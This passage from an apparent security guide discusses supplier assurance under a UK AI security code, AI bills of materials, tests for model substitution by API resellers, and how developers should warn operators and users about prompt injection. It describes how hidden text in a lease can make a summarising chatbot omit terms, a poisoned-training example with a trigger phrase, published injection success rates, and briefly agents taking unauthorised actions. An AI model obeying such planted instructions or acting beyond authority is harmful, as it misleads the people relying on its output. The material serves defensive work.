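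None of these documents shows how well a model resists hidden instructions. ISO 42001 is easy to misread on this point, because a company can manage its AI carefully and still sell a model that obeys instructions hidden in a lease. The reports also go out of date. By the end of November, a report covering the year to March is eight months old. Suppliers often cover the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, which is no better evidence than a questionnaire answer.

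Summaries of outside penetration tests come closer to showing whether somebody could break in. They describe what particular testers achieved in a limited time against one version of a system, and suppliers usually remove details that would help an attacker. The firm should at least ask when the test took place, what the testers were not allowed to test, and whether they returned to check the fixes. Even an accurate summary may cover a part of the system that an attacker can avoid, as LiteLLM's customers found when the October attacker bypassed the gateway that outside auditors had examined.

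### Contract terms

A contract can entitle the customer to information later, but it doesn't show that the supplier is secure. Sotiropoulos recommends that cloud contracts set out who is responsible for data protection, access controls, incident response and audits. In his chatbot scenario, a model provider refuses to put the requested protections in its contract, so the developers switch to a provider whose terms cover encryption, data isolation, retention and logging, and ban training on customers' data. In his other three scenarios, one of which involves a small organisation, the customer only reviews the cloud provider's documentation.

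An audit clause lets the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier. A cloud company with thousands of customers won't want them all inspecting its data centres, so the clause often entitles them only to a copy of the latest SOC 2 report. The clause is still worth having if the supplier would otherwise keep the report private.

The usefulness of an incident clause depends on what triggers the notice and when the notice period begins. A duty to report "confirmed breaches" within 72 hours would not have covered LiteLLM's exposed key in May, because no attacker is known to have used it until October. A better clause for the lease firm would also cover exposed credentials and suspected intrusions, and the notice period would begin when the supplier first suspects a problem. The clause could also require notice of model changes, since these can spoil the summaries without any breach.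 Many standard contracts let the supplier change the terms by posting new ones online, so the firm should keep a dated copy.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program. If a package turns out to be malicious, a customer with an SBOM can find out within minutes whether they are affected. Ordinary SBOMs leave out models and datasets, and lists that included them were still emerging when Sotiropoulos wrote his guide. He advised organisations to rely on version records and checksums in the meantime.

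Governments have since agreed on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea to 2023, when the US agency CISA stated that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data. The G7 countries' cyber security agencies published a shared vision in 2025. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with a list of minimum elements, its first guidance on the subject. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* names the seven groups into which these elements fall:

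- metadata about the list itself
- properties of the whole system
- models
- datasets
- infrastructure
- security properties
- performance indicators

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies entries in the G7 list that an ordinary SBOM lacks, including a model's lineage and training, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and its protections against prompt injection. The list supplements ordinary SBOMs. It is voluntary guidance, and ANSSI, the French cyber agency, expects revisions (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

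The rules for ordinary SBOMs changed soon afterwards, on 29 July 2026, when CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that the new elements replace a US list from 2021 and apply to all software, including AI software and software that customers use over the internet. They also tell software buyers to request SBOMs. The lease firm can cite this guidance when it asks its model company for an SBOM, although the company can still decline.

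#### How far to trust the list

An AI bill of materials can be incomplete, out of date or false, and some entries are easier for a customer to check than others. The firm can scan its own copy of the gateway and compare the packages it finds with the supplier's list. It can't do this with a hosted model, and hardly anyone outside a model company can check an entry on training data.

The underlying records are often poor. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that information on Hugging Face about where models come from is patchy and rarely cryptographically signed. A supplier that builds on one of those models can only repeat what the model's maker recorded. Cesarano and Monperrus also object that AI bills of materials describe components individually, without connecting them across companies. The G7's lineage entries partly address this by naming a parent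 model, but they don't prove that the new model was derived from it.

Suppliers also have reasons to disclose little. Cesarano and Monperrus mention data licences that forbid disclosure, training methods that are trade secrets, and the fear that a detailed list will invite lawsuits. They propose signed statements that confirm one property of a model without revealing the details behind it. They also expect that regulation or contracts will have to force some disclosure.

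A bill of materials lists the components of one version of a system. An accurate entry for LiteLLM 1.107.0 would not have shown that the version carried malware, but it would have helped customers a few hours later, when they needed to know who had installed it.

### Hashes and signed build records

Under 8.1.2, developers must release cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. This is one of the few kinds of evidence the Code makes mandatory. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A customer can therefore check a downloaded model by computing its hash and comparing it with the published value. The published value should come from a different place than the file, because an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash next to it.

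Suppose the lease firm stops renting its model and downloads an open one instead. The maker says it trained the model on 50,000 licensed leases, but doesn't know that an intruder added 300 more. Each of the added leases contains an unusual phrase and comes with a summary that leaves out the rent increase. After training, the maker publishes the model file and its hash. The firm downloads the file, computes the hash and gets the same result.

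The match proves that the firm has exactly the file the maker published. It doesn't prove that the maker trained the model on the 50,000 leases alone, because the maker computed the hash after the model was compromised. Repeating the training wouldn't settle this either, since the hash would differ even if the maker had trained the published model as claimed. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that researchers might one day work out how much untampered training runs normally differ, so that an outsider could check whether a model falls within that range.

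Suppliers can provide signed records of how they built a package. The open framework in-toto produces a signed record for each step of a build pipeline, and SLSA, a related scheme, defines increasing levels of assurance based on such records. Customers can use them to check that a package came from the expected source code and pipeline. This helps against an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads a package from elsewhere, but not against one who controls the pipeline, as in LiteLLM's October compromise, where the signature was genuine.

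Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these records shift trust from the file to whoever signs for it. An intruder in the training cluster can get a valid record for a poisoned model. Both schemes also depend on a product having one parent and on a repeated step giving the same result, so they don't fit a model merged from three others. Confidential computing could let the hardware sign the record, but not yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

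A hash or build record remains correct even after researchers find a serious flaw in the file it describes, so the customer still has to follow the supplier's security notices.

### Checking which model a service runs

Customers of a hosted model don't receive a file they can hash, so they have to trust that the provider runs the model they pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that the cost of running large models gives providers a reason to cheat. A provider could secretly use a smaller model or a compressed version of the right one. The monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues can detect that a service has changed, but it would miss a provider that had used the wrong model from the start.

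#### Unofficial resellers

The best evidence of model substitution comes from tests of resellers with no documented route to the models they sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, or 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. For example, the model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

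The 11 mismatches may not all be fraud. In four of them, the match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, a substitution unlikely to save money. Those cases could be due to errors in the method or careless routing. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, but not proof.

A correct match doesn't guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's service and about 37% through each reseller, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers may have changed its settings or cut its answers short, but the test scores can't show which.

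The study excluded ordinary cloud companies and gateways such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests, so these figures don't apply to them. Simple due diligence would also have ruled out most of the 17 resellers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, only one had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

#### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

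Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models are bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number or a colour, each model has its favourites. The researchers put five such questions to a service 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, usually the model's official API. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both services behave identically. The five p-values then go into one statistic:

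T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − pᵢ)]

The combined p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. Suppose four questions show nothing unusual (p = 0.5) and the fifth gives p = 0.001. The first four add zero to the sum and the fifth adds about 318, so T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. Averaging the p-values would have given 0.4, obscuring the fifth result.

In tests on 16 models, the method clearly separated honest services from substitutes. For the four models that the researchers priced, audits cost less than five US cents each and were right more than 99.5% of the time. But that average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest service per model, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. The researchers aimed for 5%, at which a customer who runs the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

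False alarms are much more common if the provider changes the settings. When the researchers asked for a slightly different answer format or style, the test flagged an unchanged DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time. A failed test therefore shows that the service behaves differently from the reference, which could have several causes. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test's unusual questions and send only those to the real model. Miao and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

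Providers might instead substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) to catch this. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the service:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability) of the word or word fragment that the service produced at position t, Hₜ is the expected surprise there under the model, and σₜ² is its variance. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. Too many such answers suggest that a different model wrote some of the answers.

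With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest endpoints. In tests where 10% of answers came from other models, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never in one. The substitute in that setting was the previous release of the same model, which a provider might keep running to save money.

| Method | Kind of substitution tested | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
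|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, tested by Zhang and colleagues | All requests | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing, an older statistical test, also tested by Zhang and colleagues | All requests | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| Miao and colleagues | All requests | 5% intended | About 0.5% at most, for four models |
| *API-TAIL* | 10% of requests | Up to 6.9% | From 0% to 100%, with a median of 1% |

The rows come from different models and conditions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The first two rows are based on only three honest and three dishonest test services. Partial substitution is clearly much harder to detect, though. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing missed every case in the main *API-TAIL* comparison.

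All four methods need a trustworthy reference to compare with, which for a proprietary model is normally the model company's own service. The lease firm buys directly from that company, so it would be comparing the service with itself. It could store a fingerprint now and notice later changes, but it couldn't show that the company had ever run the advertised model. *API-TAIL* avoids this problem only for models with published weights.

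### When a supplier won't answer

A bank that spends millions on AI can insist on an audit clause, but a firm with six employees will more likely be sent a link to a web page. Sotiropoulos allows for this in his scenario of a small organisation that builds its own language model. The team asks its cloud and other providers for evidence that they follow the Code. If a provider has none, the team reads its public documentation, judges whether the provider complies and records the findings on a wiki page. Where outside parties handle risks, he suggests sending those parties a short self-assessment checklist and limiting the number of complex outside services.

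The firm can rule out a bad supplier by reading its documentation. In an hour, the firm can find out whether a model company trains on customers' data by default, how long it keeps requests, whether it offers dated model versions and where to report a vulnerability. Developers and operators that follow the Code have to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so a missing one is a bad sign. The firm can then compare two suppliers and choose the better one, which is usually the only bargaining power it has. Keeping a dated copy of the documentation also helps the firm notice when a supplier removes a promise without announcing it.

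But this doesn't verify anything, because a careless supplier can publish the same sentence about encryption as a careful one. The wiki page probably satisfies the due diligence requirement in 2.7, since the Code sets no minimum. It seems unlikely to satisfy 3.3, which recommends assurance that the outside party can address the risk.

Small firms benefit from the demands of large ones. Once a model company has paid for a SOC 2 report because banks insist on it, showing the report to another customer costs very little, so the lease firm should ask for it even if it expects a refusal. The firm can also do some checks on its own, such as comparing hashes, scanning its copy of the gateway and running its 50 known leases.

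The wiki page should list the questions that the supplier didn't answer. If the model company won't say who can read customers' requests, the firm can assume that many people can and remove tenants' names before sending a lease. If the firm can't find a control like that for an important gap, it has to either use another supplier or give its users the written justification that 7.2 requires.

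## How a threat the developer cannot resolve is passed on

The lease firm's assessment left one threat rated high. A landlord can change the chatbot's summary by hiding text in a lease, and neither the firm nor the model company knows how to prevent this completely. Provision 3.2 of the Code sets out whom they must tell.

### The wording of provision 3.2

The provision requires that system operators be told about AI security threats "that cannot be resolved by Developers", so that they can threat-model their own systems. Operators must in turn inform end-users, "so they are made aware of these threats". The provision recommends including detailed descriptions of the risks, the potential impacts, and actions that would address or monitor the threats.

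The first two sentences use "shall" and the third uses "should". A model company could therefore argue that it meets the Code by stating in one line of its documentation that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection. The first sentence's stated purpose weakens this argument, because an operator can't threat-model an attack without knowing how it would arrive. But DSIT doesn't specify the minimum information a disclosure must contain.

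Provisions 10.2 and 10.2.1 partly make up for this. They require operators to give end-users guidance that highlights limitations and potential failure modes, and an outside developer to supply the information operators need for it. A summary that leaves out a rent increase is surely a failure mode, so the lease firm still has to tell its customers this could happen, though it could do so in a user guide without mentioning attackers.

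DSIT sets no deadline for the notice and doesn't require anyone to update or withdraw it once a fix exists. Several other provisions require operators to inform end-users "in an accessible way", but 3.2 lacks that phrase, so a paragraph deep in a technical manual might satisfy it. No one has to tell affected entities either. The tenant who gets bad advice because of a false summary is not an end-user of the chatbot, so 3.2 doesn't entitle them to a warning.

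### Why a threat stays open

A threat can remain unresolved because nobody knows a complete fix. Prompt injection is the main example, and developers may have to keep a notice about it in place for years.

Sometimes only a supplier can fix a flaw. If the flaw is in the library that extracts text from leases, the firm can isolate the library but has to wait for its maintainers to repair it. The notice should give the affected version and a way to reduce the risk in the meantime. The firm can withdraw the notice once it installs the repaired version.

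The developer may also choose not to fix a problem it could fix, because the fix costs too much or the behaviour is intended. For example, the firm may want the chatbot to follow notes such as "summarise section 4 first" that some letting agents put in their lease templates. A researcher who reports that the chatbot obeys text in documents might then be told that it works as designed. IBM's testers got a similar answer from the team that treated tagging a bug report as consent to anything the assistant did.

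The requirement to pass on threats that "cannot be resolved" doesn't naturally cover a threat that the developer could fix but has declined to. Provision 11.1 gives developers a reason to make the fix, because it requires them to supply security updates "where possible", but it doesn't require them to disclose a refusal. A developer could therefore read the two provisions as allowing it to tell nobody. The operator is exposed whether the developer can't fix the threat or won't, so it makes sense to treat a declined fix as an unresolved threat too.

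NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Sotiropoulos lists as a reference for 3.2, is broader on this point. In its Manage 1.4 practice, an organisation documents the negative residual risks to those who acquire its AI system and to end-users. NIST defines these as the sum of all unmitigated risks, whatever the reason for leaving them. But Manage 1.4 covers only documentation, so an organisation could follow it without sharing the record with anyone. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) builds on the NIST framework. It also recommends recording which controls the developer considered and why it chose as it did, and sharing much of the documentation publicly.

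The notice should also explain why the threat is unresolved. An operator told that a fix is impossible can plan around the threat, and one told that the developer found the fix too expensive can offer to pay for it or choose another product.

### Why prompt injection persists

When a letting agent asks for a summary, the firm's application joins its own instructions, the agent's question and the text of the landlord's lease into one prompt. The model predicts each token from everything before it, so the firm's instructions and the lease go into the same calculation. The firm can put markers around the lease, and the model company can train the model to prioritize the firm's instructions. Both measures only change the probabilities of the next token, which a sentence in the lease that looks like an instruction also changes.

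In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form. If the program pastes that text straight into its query, the database carries out the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate place for the text, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

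Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, train models to ignore them, and mark more clearly which part of a prompt is data. These methods can make attacks fail more often, but attackers can keep trying. If the methods cut the success rate to one in 1,000, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). By contrast, a million SQL injection attempts against a correctly parameterised query would all fail. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because attacks can be reworded endlessly, and of products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

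He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so ordinary software should limit what a confused model can do. He likes a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A landlord has no right to open other people's leases, so the chatbot shouldn't be able to open them while it reads the landlord's document.

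Limits of this kind work well for actions but do little for summaries, because the harm from a false summary comes from the words themselves, and the firm can't forbid the chatbot to write. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The lease firm might reach that conclusion about sending rent notices automatically and still offer summaries that a person checks.

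Models have changed a lot since his post, but the NCSC's more recent advice is similar. In August 2026 it published interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the agency warned organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommended sandboxes, short-lived credentials, network connections that are off by default, and a way to halt an agent immediately. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice. In earlier guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it also told organisations to understand their dependencies and plan for failure.

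Other specialists agree about the weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that agents inherit it from the language models inside them. In October 2025, *Agentic AI and Security* quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Schneier's statement is about complete security, and a system that falls short of that can still resist most attempts.

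### From developer to operator to end-user

If a letting agency with 40 branches builds the firm's chatbot into its office system, the agency becomes a system operator, the firm is the developer, and the branch staff are end-users.

The agency's IT manager has to work out whether the threat applies to the office system and how much harm it could do there, so the firm has to explain in the notice how an attack arrives, which functions it affects, what the chatbot can access, and which controls help. The manager can then check who can upload documents and whether other software uses the summaries. The firm can't do this for the agency because it doesn't know that the agency copies the rent from each summary into its reminder letters.

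Branch staff can't change the system, but they can compare a summary with the lease, refuse a suspicious file, report an odd result or stop using the chatbot. A notice that helps with none of these is of little use to them, so the operator has to rewrite what it received. This goes somewhat against the wording of 3.2, which has operators pass on "this information", and it lets an operator that wants its staff to keep using the product soften the warning.

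Sotiropoulos gives an example of this duty for each of his four scenarios.

| System | Threat | What he suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that summarises documents | Indirect prompt injection | Make operators aware, so that they can add PDF checks and reviews |
| Fraud detection | Evasion, in which criminals shape a transaction so that the model misses it | Notify operators, so that they monitor inputs for suspicious patterns in real time |
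| Platform that sells access to a language model | The model's known risks | Describe the risks and how to reduce them in the public API documentation |
| Open-access language model | Misuse to produce biased or harmful text | Inform the model's users and recommend safeguards such as content moderation |

The chatbot and fraud examples are the most useful, because they connect a particular threat to something the operator can do. A PDF check could find white text on a white page, though it would miss an instruction written as an ordinary clause. In the platform example, operators have to find the warning themselves, and they won't notice a new one unless they reread the documentation. The open-access example is about misuse more than an attack on the system, and Sotiropoulos puts misuse outside the guide's scope. None of the four examples shows what an operator should write to its end-users.

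### A sample notice in two versions

The firm could send this to the agency's IT manager:

> This notice of 1 December 2026 covers all versions of the lease chatbot. Anyone who writes or edits a lease can include text, which may be invisible on the page, that makes the chatbot omit or misstate a term in its summaries and answers. In our tests, 4 of 100 planted instructions changed a summary and none opened another customer's file, but a determined attacker may do better. We can't remove this threat because the language model doesn't reliably separate instructions from the documents it reads. To limit the harm, we give the chatbot access only to your own folder, and we display the original rent, date and break clauses beside each summary. A keyword search selects those clauses without using the model. We ask you to have a person check each summary before other software acts on it, and to keep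 the original clauses and the staff warning on screen. We also ask you to flag PDFs that contain text a reader can't see, although this won't catch instructions in visible text, and to keep uploaded files and summaries for 90 days and send us any that look wrong. We will review this notice by 1 March 2027, and earlier if we change the model.

The agency could then show its staff this:

> **Check the rent, dates and break clauses against the lease before you use this summary.** Somebody may have hidden text in the lease that makes the summary wrong. The original clauses are on the right. If one is missing or doesn't match, read the full lease and tell the IT help desk.

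The two versions describe the same threat, but the staff version puts the action first and leaves out the test results and the explanation of the model. The staff version arguably falls short of the "detailed descriptions" that 3.2 recommends. But a letting agent with a tenant waiting needs to know which clauses to check, and a link to the longer version would give the details to anyone who wants them.

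If a model selected the clauses instead of a keyword search, it could also follow a hidden instruction to leave one out, and staff would then be checking a false summary against an incomplete list. The keyword search can still miss an unusually worded clause, so staff are warned to check the full lease if anything is missing.

The agency's IT manager should also act on the first request in the notice. If the system keeps copying the rent straight from the summary into the reminder letters, an alert employee at one branch won't stop it from sending the wrong figure.

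### Newly found flaws

A researcher who discovers a flaw that the maker can fix normally uses coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details become public once customers can protect themselves. Wiz did this with the flaw in NVIDIA's container software, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days after Wiz's report. Announcing the flaw on the first day would have told attackers about it before customers had an update to fix it.

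The Code covers vulnerability reporting and security updates separately from 3.2. Developers and operators must publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities to them (6.4). Developers must then supply patches where possible and notify operators, who must deliver the patches to end-users (11.1). Operators must also tell end-users about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly (10.2.2).

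Keeping quiet about a threat makes sense while a patch is on its way, but if the developer can't resolve the threat, silence would leave operators exposed indefinitely. DSIT doesn't specify when a slow repair, such as one that will take a year, counts as unresolvable. A sensible rule would be for the developer to warn operators once it can't give a date for the fix, or sooner if they could protect themselves in the meantime. This rule would fit well in the contingency plans that Provision 11.1.1 requires developers to have for risks they can't fix with an update.

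One report can trigger both duties. Suppose a researcher shows that the firm's software passes invisible text from a PDF to the model. The firm can patch this by discarding the text, but an instruction in visible text will still work. If the firm announces in the release note that it has fixed prompt injection, the agency may well stop checking summaries. The firm should instead say that the patch blocks one route of attack and that the notice about hidden instructions still applies.

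### How much detail to publish

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But that day the NSA also urged those who own, run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which can withstand quantum computers. It also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use, some of which are common on websites.

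The combination of reassurance and urgency confused people. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

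The companies were more specific about what is safe. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They advised everyone to follow the NSA's steps. They are also bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

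The statement isn't a notice under 3.2, because the companies found the weaknesses in cryptography that is used far beyond AI systems, but it is still a good test of how little a warning can contain. Judged by the third sentence of 3.2, it only outlines the risk and barely describes the possible impact, but it recommends a clear action. Such a brief warning can work because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. If the statement named the algorithm, attackers would know where to look, while defenders would mostly learn which systems to replace first.

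That information is still worth having. An organisation with hundreds of systems can't replace the encryption in all of them at once, and without the name it may start with the wrong ones. It also has to trust the companies and the government about how serious the problem is. The lease firm can do even less, because most of its encryption comes from its cloud and model companies. It can install updates and ask those companies when they will switch.

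Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument also implies that withholding the details of a threat may protect people only for a limited and uncertain time.

The case for publishing is stronger with prompt injection. The term dates from 2022, so a general description tells attackers very little, and operators need to know how the attack works because the right defence depends on what each system can do. But publishing the exact text that fooled the firm's chatbot would help a dishonest landlord, and blocking that text would protect the agency only until somebody changed the wording. The firm can publish the attack's route and consequences and share its test cases privately, which would also follow the recommendation in 9.3 to share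 test findings with operators.

Barrett and colleagues similarly accept that developers can leave vulnerability details out of public documents, especially if auditors or organisations that share security information receive them. However, a small operator may belong to no such organisation and see only the public version.

Anything an operator tells the end-users of a public chatbot also reaches attackers, since anyone can be an end-user. Provision 3.2 makes no exception for this, but it doesn't require the operator to reveal which inputs make an attack work. A shop can therefore warn customers that reviews may contain hidden instructions without printing an example.

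### Where the chain breaks

If the lease firm buys access to its model through a reseller outside the Code's scope, a warning may reach only the reseller, because the model company may not know about the firm. The firm can avoid this by subscribing to the model company's security notices or by signing a contract that requires the reseller to forward them.

Developers of open models often don't know who uses them. Anyone can download a copy, and the developer can't recall or repair it. DSIT acknowledges that some of the developer provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models but doesn't say in the Code itself whether 3.2 is one of them. Sotiropoulos's open-access example suggests that the duty still applies in some form. In practice, the developer can do little more than publish the warning with the model. A program that downloads the model by name won't display the warning, so the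 operator has to look for it.

Somebody who fine-tunes an open model becomes a developer under the Code and should pass on the threats that the new model inherits. But if that person copies the weights and writes the description from scratch, the original warning is lost. An entry under "security properties" in an AI bill of materials could preserve the warning, if each developer keeps the entry when making a new version.

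A system can also have several operators in a row. The agency might pay an IT contractor to run its office system. Both could then be system operators, especially under ETSI's definition, which adds those responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. But 3.2 describes only two steps, from developer to operator and from operator to end-user. The firm might notify only the contractor, which has no contact with branch staff, leaving the agency, which does, unaware of the threat.

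A notice now takes four steps to reach the branch staff, going from the model company to the firm, then to the contractor, the agency and finally the staff. If each step independently works nine times out of ten, only about 66% of notices reach the staff (0.9⁴). Each company may also shorten the text, so the recommended action could be missing by the time the staff see it.

A contract can name the company that informs end-users and require it to confirm that it has done so. The firm can also put the staff warning in the chatbot's own window, so that neither the contractor nor the agency has to forward it. This fits Barrett and colleagues' recommendation that an organisation take on the risk management tasks for which it has much better information or ability than others in the chain. Putting the warning in the window won't work if the agency connects to the chatbot through an API and designs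 its own window, because the agency then decides what its staff see.

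## What AI companies tell users, and whether users can act on it

The lease firm's notice is invented, but real companies already disclose unresolved threats, mainly in four places that reach different people.

| Form | What it contains | Main readers | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and known weaknesses of a new model | Researchers, security staff at operators | Choose another model or limit its permissions |
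| Warning in the product | A label or question next to a risky feature | End-users and administrators | Leave the feature off or refuse an action |
| Developer documentation | Instructions for installing and configuring software | Operators' programmers | Change networks, logins and versions |
| Company filing | Risks that could cost the company money | Investors | Sell their shares or question the management |

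### Attack rates in system cards

Anthropic published a 319-page system card with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Page 95 reports a prompt injection result for coding tasks, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the card for engineering teams. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the wording after a failure, succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

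That is about a fivefold improvement. But in the card's summary, Anthropic describes the new models as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and another predecessor at resisting malicious attacks on agents. The summary covers several kinds of test, so the two statements can both be true, but an operator deciding whether to upgrade a coding agent would get a very different impression from page 95 than from the summary.

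OpenAI separates attacks by how they reach the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Only the second result matters much for the lease firm, because a dishonest landlord's attack would arrive in outside content rather than through the chat.

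OpenAI also publishes a short summary for people who won't read a whole card. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps a customer choose between the two models, but it doesn't help much with deciding what to let GPT-6 Astra do, because a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still fail too often for a particular job.

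#### Why the rates aren't comparable

The meaning of the 0.41% figure depends on what the testers counted. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts are independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 200 attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰). The real chance would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the attacker almost always fails. Either measure could reasonably be called an attack success rate, but the 56% chance of success under the first is more than 100 times the 0.41% under the second.

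Safeguards around the model also change the result. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic described testing a web-browsing agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. A company that tests its model without safeguards will therefore look worse than one that tests its finished product, even if the two products are equally safe.

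Three months later, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser agent with a newer model and better safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario. It said 1% was still a meaningful risk. The drop from 11.2% is encouraging, but Anthropic had changed the model, the safeguards and the test, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of any single change.

When a company replaces a test, users can't directly compare the new results with those in earlier system cards. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. Companies often need new benchmarks because attackers learn and old tests become too easy. They can still compare an old model with a new one fairly by running both on the new test.

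A test run by an outside company on many models comes closest to a fair comparison. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card for the next models, reports a further improvement against indirect injection but otherwise describes agentic safety as "holding steady". The models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, but the lease firm can't learn from any published rate how often a hidden line in a lease changes a summary. The firm's own result of 4 in 100 is more useful to it than any figure in a system card, because it comes from the firm's own prompts and documents.

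### Warnings inside products

In February 2026, OpenAI began putting a standard "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding assistant Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. Such risks are close to the Code's idea of an unresolved threat. In Codex, the label appears on the screen where a programmer gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of the risks and when such access is appropriate.

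This is a good place for a warning because the programmer is about to make the decision it concerns, and can also limit the agent to approved web addresses on the same screen. OpenAI will remove a label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. The announcement doesn't give a threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI removed a label because the risk fell or because the company became willing to accept more of it.

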